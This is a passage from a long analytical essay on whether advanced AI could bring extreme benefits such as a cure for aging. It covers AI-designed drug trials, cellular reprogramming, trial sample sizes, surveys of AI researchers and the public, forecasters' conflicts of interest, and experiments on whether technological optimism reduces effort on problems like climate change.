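| Access | Planning delivery | Finding money, staff and political support |

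Amodei accepts most of the right-hand column, but he thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients. COVID vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months. He thinks a good drug could get through the whole process in about a year, and that AI could improve animal and cell tests enough to reduce the number of failed human trials. He says medicines usually reach patients once they exist, though the collapse of funding for HIV treatment shows that this isn't guaranteed.

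His reply works well for infections, where a vaccine's benefit shows up within months. It works less well for aging, which takes decades.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

The most advanced test so far is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) describes how the drug's developers used AI to choose its target, the protein TNIK, and to generate the molecule. They went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months, then tested its safety in 78 healthy people.

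The first trial in patients was a phase 2a, a small study mainly of safety. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines. Side effects included liver problems, diarrhea and low potassium.

The main sign of benefit was a change in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that forced vital capacity rose by 98.4 milliliters in patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 milliliters in those on placebo. This is encouraging because lung capacity normally declines in this disease. But each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could account for much of the difference, and 12 weeks is a short time in a chronic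 disease.

A much better test is now under way, a 52-week trial of rentosertib with 320 patients, some of whom will get a placebo (Insilico Medicine, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). It will run at 47 centers in China and measure how fast lung capacity declines over a year (Excélsior, *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*). The first patient received the drug in September 2026. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of the trial if things go well (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

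If AI had found the target and designed the molecule in a single afternoon, rentosertib would have been ready for testing about 18 months sooner. That would help, but the last trial and approval alone will take at least twice as long. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials gets approved, according to Salkunrakentaja, so AI could save more time by choosing drugs that don't fail. One promising drug isn't enough to tell whether AI raises that proportion.

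*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, treats rentosertib as a success for AI in finding a target and refining a molecule, but ties that success to a well-characterized protein. Nobody has a comparably clear target for aging as a whole.

Hassabis expected Isomorphic to begin its first human trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. In October 2026, CzechCrunch's *Vede je jeden z otců AI* reported that the company had still not tested a drug in people. A year's delay doesn't mean the drugs will fail, but a company with perhaps the best protein models in the world has no results from patients yet.

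### Making old cells younger

Rentosertib treats a disease that mostly affects older people, whereas partial cellular reprogramming tries to reverse aging in cells. In 2006 and 2007, Shinya Yamanaka found that four proteins could turn an adult cell back into something like a stem cell. Partial reprogramming is a newer idea that uses a smaller dose of these proteins, which is meant to make an old cell younger while it keeps its function.

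In June, Ledford's *World-first* (2026) reported that a person with glaucoma had become the first to receive such a therapy in a clinical trial. The therapy, ER-100, comes from Life Biosciences. Doctors inject a disabled virus into one eye, where it carries three of Yamanaka's four genes into nerve cells. The patient then takes antibiotics for several weeks to switch the genes on (NDTV, *Sci-Fi Becomes Reality*, 2026). In earlier experiments on mice and monkeys, the same method restored some lost vision.

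The trial will include about 18 people and will mainly test safety. According to Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial*, the developers left out Yamanaka's fourth gene because it is linked to cancer, and chose the eye because any harm should stay there. If the genes stay on too long, cells may lose their specialized identity and stop working, or become cancerous.

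A good result would be important evidence that doctors can safely make some human cells younger, but it would still be far from a cure for aging. A whole-body therapy would have to reach the heart, brain, blood vessels and immune system, and a cancer risk that is acceptable in one eye may not be acceptable in every organ.

About twenty years passed between Yamanaka's discovery and the first patient. Amodei would say that researchers spent much of this time on discoveries that better scientists could have made sooner, and he may be right. But they also had to wait for cells to change and animals to recover, and later to see whether tumors appeared. Nobody knows how much of the twenty years went to waiting, and the speed of AI-driven research depends heavily on that.

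### Proving that a therapy slows aging

No trial has yet shown that a therapy makes people live longer by slowing their aging. Researchers have instead used aging clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from measurements such as proteins in the blood or chemical marks on DNA. Insilico Medicine says that patients with a serious lung disease became biologically younger on six of these clocks while taking rentosertib. This is the company's account, and a drug that relieves the disease could plausibly improve blood measurements without slowing aging elsewhere in the body.

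Clocks can also give different results for the same treatment. In the CALERIE trial, healthy adults tried to cut their calories by a quarter for two years. A 2023 analysis by Waziry and colleagues found that aging had slowed by 2–3% on one clock but had not changed significantly on others. Nobody can tell whether the diet slowed aging without knowing which clock predicts longer life.

A trial could instead count deaths. Suppose untreated 70-year-olds start with a 2% yearly risk of death, which doubles every eight years. The table shows roughly how many people the trial would need, half of them on a placebo, to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

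| Effect of the therapy from age 70 | Deaths within five years | People needed for a five-year trial | For a ten-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | – | – |
| Aging continues at half speed | 10.6% | 22,000 | 2,200 |
| Aging stops | 9.5% | 5,900 | 650 |
| Risk falls to a young adult's | 0.35% | 130 | 50 |

A complete cure would be easy to recognize. If a thousand 70-year-olds took it, about one would die in the first year instead of 21. A drug that halved the speed of aging would also be a major advance, but it would be harder to recognize, because after five years it would have prevented only about one death per hundred people. Even a ten-year trial of such a drug in 40-year-olds, who may have the most to gain, would need about 26,000 people, because so few of them would die during the trial.

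The first therapies will probably be partial ones that researchers have to improve by trial and error. If each of four rounds takes ten years, the work takes forty years, however intelligent the researchers are. If a reliable biomarker, meaning a measurable sign of aging, shows after one year whether a therapy works, the same four rounds take four years. Amodei guesses that such biomarkers may be the most important thing the field needs. He adds that a biomarker must stay reliable even when people design drugs to improve it. Gray hair, for example, is a fair sign of age, but researchers who relied on it in a trial would wrongly conclude that hair dye makes people younger.

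AI can search for better biomarkers of aging, but it needs data to check them against. The best check is a long trial that measures whether people live longer when a therapy changes the biomarker. Until such trials exist, a therapy may improve a promising biomarker without slowing aging.

### Possible dates

Amodei suggested in a 2024 essay that advanced AI could come as early as 2026 and that the results on his list might follow 5 to 10 years later, between 2031 and 2036. Hassabis has since shortened his forecast for human-level AI to two or three years, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). Adding Amodei's 5 to 10 years to that gives roughly 2033 to 2039. Both men run companies that would benefit if investors believed their forecasts.

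Amodei admits in a footnote that even if a therapy that doubles lifespans existed by then, people might not know it. Nobody alive today is over 120, so nobody can reach 150 before 2056. In 2000, the biologist Steven Austad, the more optimistic of the two, bet Olshansky that someone already alive would reach 150 by 2150.

Bostrom also thinks that AI slightly short of superintelligence is unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to get through trials and then reach enough people to affect global death rates. If death rates do change suddenly before superintelligence arrives, he thinks they are more likely to rise than fall.

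A partial therapy for aging seems quite possible within ten years of advanced AI, but a proven cure for everyone seems much less likely in that time. Superintelligence might shorten the timeline by finding a therapy so effective that its trial takes only a year. The view that a cure would come quickly depends on finding such a therapy, or a biomarker good enough to replace most of the wait for trial results.

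### What aging research to fund now

A funder who expects advanced AI soon has little reason to pay for a fifteen-year search for new aging drugs. AI would make the search less valuable, as it would the vaccine platform, because finding targets and designing molecules are the steps where AI already saves time.

Long human studies are different because even a much larger budget later can't make up for a late start. A ten-year trial that starts in 2027 will have results in 2037. If advanced AI arrives in 2030 and the trial only starts then, the results will come in 2040. Funding the trial now would save those three years. Blood samples also need to be collected early. An AI in 2035 could measure things in a sample from 2027 that nobody now thinks of measuring, and compare them with what happened to the donor, but only if someone collects the sample and keeps it.

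Rules for trials also take time to change. Rentosertib and ER-100 are both in trials for particular diseases, so researchers have a definite outcome to measure. A therapy for people who are merely old needs an agreed definition of success. Funders could bring regulators and researchers together to decide which biomarkers would be good enough for provisional approval, and what follow-up studies companies would have to do afterwards. If AI later produces a hundred promising therapies in a year, having these rules ready could save more time than finding one more candidate today.

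Whether such work deserves money before AI safety is a separate question. If a grant has a 1% chance of bringing a cure for aging forward by one year, and the cure would prevent nearly all of the 62 million deaths in that year, the grant prevents about 600,000 deaths on average. A safety grant could prevent as many deaths among people now alive by lowering the chance of AI killing everyone by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Both probabilities are guesses, and a funder would have to justify them for actual grants.

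If advanced AI is decades away, the case for ordinary aging research is stronger. Someone who thinks such a delay is reasonably likely should therefore keep supporting some of this research, though probably with more emphasis on data and biomarkers, which are useful whether AI arrives early or late.

### Treatments that arrive before superintelligence

Aging research might also affect how soon people should want superintelligence. On the person-affecting view, waiting for AI to become safer does less harm if better medicine keeps more people alive in the meantime.

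Bostrom tests this by supposing that the death rate falls to that of a healthy young adult as soon as developers have a system they could launch. The table shows the best length for a pause when that system is five years away and safety research follows the slower of his schedules.

| Starting risk from AI | Ordinary death rate | Low death rate | Low death rate, less discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
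| 20% | 9 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 7.4 years | 22.2 years |
| 95% | 5.0 years | 13.6 years | 29.4 years |

The last column of results discounts future years at 1.5%, while the first two use 3%, so its increase doesn't come from better medicine alone. Bostrom describes the effect at 3% as real but not dramatic, partly because most of the safety progress comes early in the pause. At a starting risk of 50%, the five extra years lower the risk at launch only from about 20% to 16%.

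He also considers a case where people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, when the risk from AI is minimal. People would face five years at the present death rate and 45 at about a tenth of it, which together carry about the same risk of death as nine and a half years at the present rate. The treatments don't have to exist yet, because good evidence that they are coming already raises people's life expectancy.

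More modest therapies would help too. With the corrected death rate of 0.8%, a starting risk of 50% and safety work that lowers the risk by 10% a year, the simple delay formula gave a best wait of 20 years. If medicine halves the death rate, the best wait becomes almost 28 years. By the eight-year rule, halving the death rate only requires a therapy that gives everyone the death rate of someone eight years younger.

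The weak point is timing. Bostrom considers such breakthroughs more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. If Hassabis is right about when human-level AI will arrive, no aging drug that enters trials now will be approved before then. The better hope in that case is to use specialized AI for medicine, which Bostrom mentions as a possible source of early treatments, while holding back more general systems. That requires a biology system good enough to help with aging without being dangerous, but Amodei's version of the fast view assumes AI that can do nearly everything.

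On the impersonal view, fewer deaths during the wait would hardly change the best launch date, because that date depends on the risk of extinction. But anyone who wants the world to wait forty years has to persuade people who would otherwise die during the wait, and many of them would agree more readily if they expected to survive it.

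## Who expects extreme benefits, and how far to trust them

Most AI researchers think AI will do more good than harm. Far fewer expect benefits as large as a cure for aging or an end to the other existential risks, and the people who most confidently predict such benefits often have something to gain from saying so.

### What AI researchers expect

The most detailed answers come from the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, for which the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to give a probability for each of five long-run effects on humanity. A LessWrong post, *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, lists the results for the 2,704 who answered the question.

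| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as human lives quickly getting much better | 10% | 23% |
| More good than bad | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 9% |

Half of the researchers gave an extremely good outcome a chance of 10% or less. The mean was 23%, so the other half must have averaged at least 36%. The typical researcher therefore considers an extremely good outcome possible but unlikely, while a minority is much more hopeful.

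These numbers apply only if the machines get built. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of that should cut the 10% to 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey partly because not every researcher accepts the assumption that they will be. He also doubted that most people who answer such surveys analyze the risks carefully. He was complaining about the extinction questions, but his doubts apply equally to the hopeful answers.

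AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It invited nearly 20,000 researchers, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. It gives no matching figure for extremely good outcomes, so it doesn't show whether researchers also came to see those as more likely. Over the next five years, 34% of respondents wanted faster global progress, 34% wanted slower progress and 29% wanted the current pace. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

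*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, which asked about hopes and worries instead of probabilities. The team, based at University College London, analyzed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in June and July 2024. Of these, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The 87% includes people who think the benefits only balance the risks, so it is weak evidence of how many are optimists. Respondents were enthusiastic about improvements in education and work, which are much smaller than the extreme benefits considered here. When asked what worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use.

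That 3% is consistent with the 10% in the AI Impacts survey, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something that seems nearly certain, such as fraud or fake news.

### Forecasts about science and health

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics. This forecast may already look too cautious, since in September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. Murphy and colleagues add that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the claims by heads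 of AI companies about imminent superintelligence.

The closest thing to a forecast of extreme health benefits is a question put to experts about three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI develops new cures for cancer by itself, does years of research in days or weeks, writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes every human software engineer. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement on the EA Forum, reports that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and a slow scenario a 28% chance.

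A reader replied that the institute had probably misreported the answers. A related post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), objects to presenting the answers as probabilities without more attention to the question's wording, which had changed people's estimates in one of the institute's own surveys on existential risk. Even if the 23% is a real probability, it covers the whole bundle. An expert who expects new cancer cures but no great novels would have to give the cures alone a higher chance than the bundle. New cancer cures would still be far from a cure for aging.

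The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts of when AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expects this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do, even though they gave much lower odds of an AI catastrophe in the 2022 tournament.

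### Experts and the public

In a Pew Research Center study published in 2025, 56% of American AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. For AI's effect on jobs, the figures were 73% and 23%, according to PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing*. Pew's experts were people who worked on AI and had written or presented something for an AI conference. PC Gamer compared their enthusiasm to that of a man selling a health tonic.

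The gap may be real, but public opinion on AI depends so much on the question asked that the exact numbers mean little. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll found that 9% of American adults expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, a Rethink Priorities (2023) poll of 2,444 adults put the figure at 48%. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves" had frightened people. Just Capital's *New Research Reveals How Public Expectations on AI Are Shifting* (2026) reported that 66% of 1,000 adults expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found more pessimism than optimism among 2,051 adults, although most of them thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs.

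### No question about aging or the other existential risks

None of the survey questions described above is about whether AI would cure aging, or make extinction from pandemics or nuclear war less likely. There are only rough substitutes. In one, Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the most likely cause of human extinction, and 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. People who fear nuclear war most would benefit greatly from an AI that prevented it, but Rethink Priorities didn't ask whether they expected AI to do that.

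Older editions of the LessWrong community's census included a question about how likely it was that at least one person living at the time would reach the age of 1,000. Respondents could give a high probability without expecting a cure for everyone, because one person reaching that age would be enough. The question also didn't cover whether AI would be responsible. LessWrong readers aren't typical either, since AI and life extension have been favorite subjects there for years.

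The answer to the missing question could change what the other answers imply. In Bostrom's model with 3% discounting, a successful launch of superintelligence is worth about 15 more years than ordinary life, while extinction loses 18. Launching would gain about 3.5 years per person on average and lose 1.6 if the mean answers from 2023 are right, every extremely bad outcome is extinction, and every extremely good one includes a cure for aging. If only half of the extremely good outcomes include a cure, the gain falls to 1.7 years, barely more than the loss. A researcher who imagines great wealth and one who imagines 1,400-year lives can both tick "extremely good", but only the longer lives would give people much reason to take the risk.

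### Whether hope and fear go together

Extreme benefits and extreme harms both require very powerful AI, so people who doubt that AI will become that powerful have little reason to expect either. The researchers most hopeful about AI might therefore also be among the most afraid of it.

The evidence is mixed on whether optimism about AI goes with worry about it. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. But the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5% across the whole sample, so at least half of all the researchers gave it that much. The optimists were therefore about as worried as researchers overall, or slightly less.

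O'Donovan and colleagues describe a more relevant survey by Bao and others. Among 2,352 AI scientists, the most common view, held by 41%, was that AI has both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive. "High" risk in that survey need not mean extinction.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a small survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. Of these researchers, 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good, and about 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 12% must have held both views.

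Expecting powerful AI doesn't by itself make people afraid of it. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together, in April and May 2023, 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. Yet both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

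Much of the disagreement was about how long people would stay in charge. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The two groups were much closer on the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction or the loss of half the population, which they put at 40% and 30%. The skeptics' view is compatible with AI doing most medical research this century, and perhaps curing aging, while humans remain in control. But it gives less reason to expect AI to end the time of perils soon, because the most hopeful version of that idea requires AI to keep order among rival governments.

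In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found a sharper division among 111 AI experts. Those who wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, that future AI would be a tool without goals of its own, and that people could always switch it off. None of Field's nine statements mentions benefits, so wanting AGI soon is only a proxy for expecting a lot from it. Someone might want it soon merely because it seems harmless.

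Even so, the division was far from complete. In Field's sample, 51% wanted such AI soon or as fast as possible, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, more than half of those who wanted it soon must also have thought the risks deserved concern. Amodei similarly expects some of the largest benefits and still wants to slow down.

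### Who gains from optimism

The heads of AI companies have an obvious incentive to promise large benefits. A company that might cure most diseases can raise money and recruit researchers more easily than one that makes a good office assistant, and governments may hesitate to restrict it. Just Capital found that 94% of 100 investors and about 90% of 103 corporate leaders expected AI to be a net positive within five years, compared with 66% of the public. Financial interests may explain some of this gap, but people also invest in AI because they are already optimistic about it.

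A fairer test compares people with similar expertise but different employers. Karanam notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that in the London team's survey, the share most worried about existential risk was about the same in universities and industry. Field found that 36% of industry experts wanted artificial general intelligence as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics, but the industry group had only 18 people. Neither result suggests that a company salary explains most of the optimism. Academics aren't neutral either, because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to make it their career. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict advanced AI, cites an AI Impacts page on this selection effect.

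A conflict of interest makes a person's statement weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the statement false. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of a cure for aging by 2050. Suppose also that an executive would publicly predict the cure with 90% probability if it were coming and 80% if it weren't, because the prediction is good for business either way. Hearing the prediction should raise your estimate only to about 22%. A scientist with nothing to gain might make the same prediction with 60% probability if the cure were coming and 20% if it weren't, which should raise your estimate to about 43%. So it is better to ignore most of an executive's confidence and look at the reasons given.

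Incentives affect what people say about danger too, though it is hard to tell in which direction. A warning that AI could kill everyone also advertises how powerful the product is. In a series of interviews with current and former employees of AI companies, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, from which he resigned in September 2026. He wrote that executives try "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), though nobody outside those conversations can check this.

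### Who has been right about AI so far

Executives' forecasts of AI itself have a mixed record. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the expert panel's forecasts with two famous predictions. Elon Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, but the year ended without agreement that this had happened. Amodei said in early 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, so his deadline is the end of next year.

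But researchers who don't run AI companies have moved toward the executives' forecasts. In 2016, the AI Impacts respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one. People who dismissed the executives in 2016 because of their financial interests would have relied on forecasts that the researchers later abandoned.

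The researchers' answers also seem inconsistent. The latest survey gives a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but it doesn't give the same chance to full automation of every occupation until 2098. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so the dates should be much closer. AI Impacts says it isn't clear why they differ so much. Until somebody explains the gap, a calculation can't rely heavily on the 10% or 23% chance that the same people give to an extremely good outcome. Even someone who was right about AI's abilities could be wrong about medicine, where people still have to wait for trials.

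### Wishing for a cure

Almost everyone would prefer not to die, so critics suspect that people who predict a cure for aging are engaged in wishful thinking. A well-known version comes from Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT. In the early 1990s she looked at colleagues who had predicted when people would be able to move their minds into computers, and found that the dates roughly matched the years in which those colleagues would turn 70. The writer Kevin Kelly later named the pattern after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed something similar.

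In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the related claim that people tend to predict human-level AI will arrive just before they die. They compared 95 dated predictions with the predictors' life expectancies and found no such tendency. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

That habit could produce Maes's pattern without any fear of death. If people of any age say that a breakthrough is about twenty years away, those in their early fifties will give dates soon after they turn 70. But Armstrong and Sotala studied predictions about AI, so their result doesn't rule out wishful thinking about aging, where the personal motive is much stronger. A good test would compare predictions of a cure by people of different ages who know the same biology. If 70-year-olds regularly gave earlier dates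 than 30-year-olds, fear of death would be a plausible reason.

Amodei and Hassabis don't fit the pattern well, because the dates they predict fall long before either of them will be old. Yudkowsky fits it even less, because wishful thinking would have led him to a very different forecast. He presumably wants to live as much as anyone, and he has said for decades that superintelligence could end humanity's high-mortality phase, but he expects it to kill everyone if people build it with present methods.

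Wishes can also make people too skeptical of extreme benefits. Aubrey de Grey, a researcher who campaigns for treatments against aging, argues that people make peace with aging because they think it is unavoidable, and then resist evidence that it might not be. His claim is about as hard to prove as the accusation that optimists are thinking wishfully, and neither is evidence about whether a therapy will work.

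### The religious critique

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books by Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec repeat the structure of Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In those writings, the believer feels out of place in a bad world, expects a perfect one to replace it soon, and hopes to enter it in a new body that doesn't decay. In the AI version, machines bring about the new world and people move their minds into computers. Geraci also thinks such promises help researchers win prestige and funding.

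Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a more political criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, money and a promise of utopia through AI, and inherit ideas from 20th-century eugenics. They think this promise lets companies excuse harm to people today by pointing to enormous benefits later.

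The usual reply is that a belief's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Alchemists wanted to turn other metals into gold for reasons that had little to do with evidence, and physicists have since done it in particle accelerators, though at great expense. A hope for very long life could have religious roots and still come true if it is biologically possible.

This is correct, but it helps the optimists less than they might want. If people would have expected salvation from AI whatever the evidence, their expectation is very weak evidence that it will come. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for each of their groups was whether the group's own peers would change their minds. When people take their beliefs from peers, a thousand believers may provide little more evidence than the few people they all listened to. Hopes for immortality make the arguments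 about trials, biomarkers and cell reprogramming neither stronger nor weaker.

The reply also doesn't address one of the arguments in Gebru and Torres's paper. They argue that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody has defined what it is for, and that companies should build systems with specific purposes instead. This objection would hold even if the hopes had no connection to religion or eugenics. Someone could also accept it and still want a cure for aging, since a system designed only for biology might help find one.

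## Whether the expectation changes what people do

People's actions can show how seriously they take extreme AI benefits, because moving a grant, stopping a training run or giving up a pension requires more sacrifice than predicting a cure for aging. However, people often change course for several reasons at once. A foundation might stop funding nuclear policy work because it expects AI to prevent wars, because its last program failed or because its trustees have a new interest. Experiments are better at separating these causes, although most of the relevant ones are about climate change.

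### Faith in scientific progress

The psychologists Marijn Meijers and Bastiaan Rutjens tested whether confidence in science makes people do less themselves. Their theory is that people want the world to feel orderly, so they feel less need to act when science seems to have problems under control. *Start making sense* (Rutjens, 2012) describes four experiments, mostly with students in the Netherlands.

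In one study, 41 students each read one of two invented newspaper articles. The hopeful article described rapid progress against cancer, HIV and climate change. The sober one said progress was real but often too slow for urgent problems. On a seven-point scale of environmental attitudes and intentions, readers of the hopeful article averaged 5.15 and readers of the sober one 5.95. The students then imagined shopping for six products, each with one organic option. The hopeful group chose 1.95 organic products on average and the sober group 3.10, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

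In another experiment, 84 people imagined running a factory that polluted the air. They chose how much of the time to run its filters, and each extra 10% cost €200,000. Those who had read the hopeful article ran the filters 70% of the time, compared with 83% for those who had read the sober one. The difference disappeared when people first recalled an event they had fully controlled. That fits the theory, because recalling the event would already have satisfied their need for control.

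The effects are surprisingly large for a short article. The measured difference in attitudes was 0.8 points, but with only 41 students, the true difference could plausibly be between 0.3 and 1.3. These experiments also had no group that read a neutral article, so the hopeful article may have lowered effort or the sober one may have raised it. The journal version's title, *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014), fits the first explanation, while the thesis chapter's title, "Questioning science fosters sustainable behavior", fits the second.

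Findings from outside the laboratory point the same way but are weaker evidence of causation. *Techno-optimistic scientists take fewer climate actions* reports a survey of 9,199 scientists in 115 countries. Those who believed that technology would largely solve the problems caused by climate change were 28% less likely to take civic action on it and 20% less likely to make big lifestyle changes. But they were also more likely to hold right-leaning political views, which could explain both the optimism and the inaction. People who don't want to give up flying may also find it convenient to believe in a technical solution.

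### A technical rescue for the climate

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. It is a closer parallel to the hope that AI will solve other problems, because it offers a specific solution that might make people less willing to cut emissions. Economists call this moral hazard, after the tendency of insured people to take less care.

In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) tested whether reading about solar geoengineering changes what people do. Of their 2,284 American participants, some read a neutral account of solar geoengineering, some read about ordinary ways to cut emissions, and the rest read about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to hide the study's purpose. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could keep the money or give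 it to one of three charities.

Of those who had read about geoengineering, 15.4% gave to the climate charity, compared with 14.3% and 14.8% in the other groups. Their support for a carbon tax and their intention to cut their own emissions didn't change significantly either. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo could rule out a change of more than about five percentage points in the chance of donating. This is good evidence against a huge effect, but since only about 15% gave at all, a five-point fall would still have meant a third fewer donors.

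Other experiments have found effects in both directions. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, found that Americans who learned about geoengineering became more supportive of a carbon tax, possibly because a proposal to dim the sun makes climate change sound more serious. But Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, found that people worried less and supported emission cuts less when they read that geoengineering was a major solution. Describing it as a partial solution had a smaller effect. Describing it as a disaster also reduced support for cutting emissions.

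In a group experiment by Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), people could pay to reduce climate damage that would affect everyone. They generally contributed more when geoengineering was available, but contributions fell as the technology became more effective and its effects more certain. People who stood to benefit most from it tended to cut their contributions, while those it might harm contributed more so that the group would rely on it less.

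This pattern may carry over to AI. Someone who is sure that AI will end pandemics may well do less about them, while someone who thinks it might help has little reason to. Doing less isn't always a mistake, because some present work is worth less if the help really is coming, as with the fifteen-year vaccine platform. The experiments measure how much effort changes, but whether the change is sensible depends on how likely the help is to come.

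People can also overestimate how complacent others will be. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022), groups of players tried to prevent a simulated climate disaster, with one player in each group acting as policymaker. According to Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, the ordinary players showed no moral hazard, but the policymakers partly expected them to. A leader who makes the same mistake might reject a useful technology, or play down good news about AI, to prevent complacency that wouldn't occur.

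### Good news about AI

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a more direct test in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They showed some of 2,142 Americans a message about how AI could save energy in buildings, others a message about how much energy AI uses, and a control group neither. Answers ran from −100 to 100.

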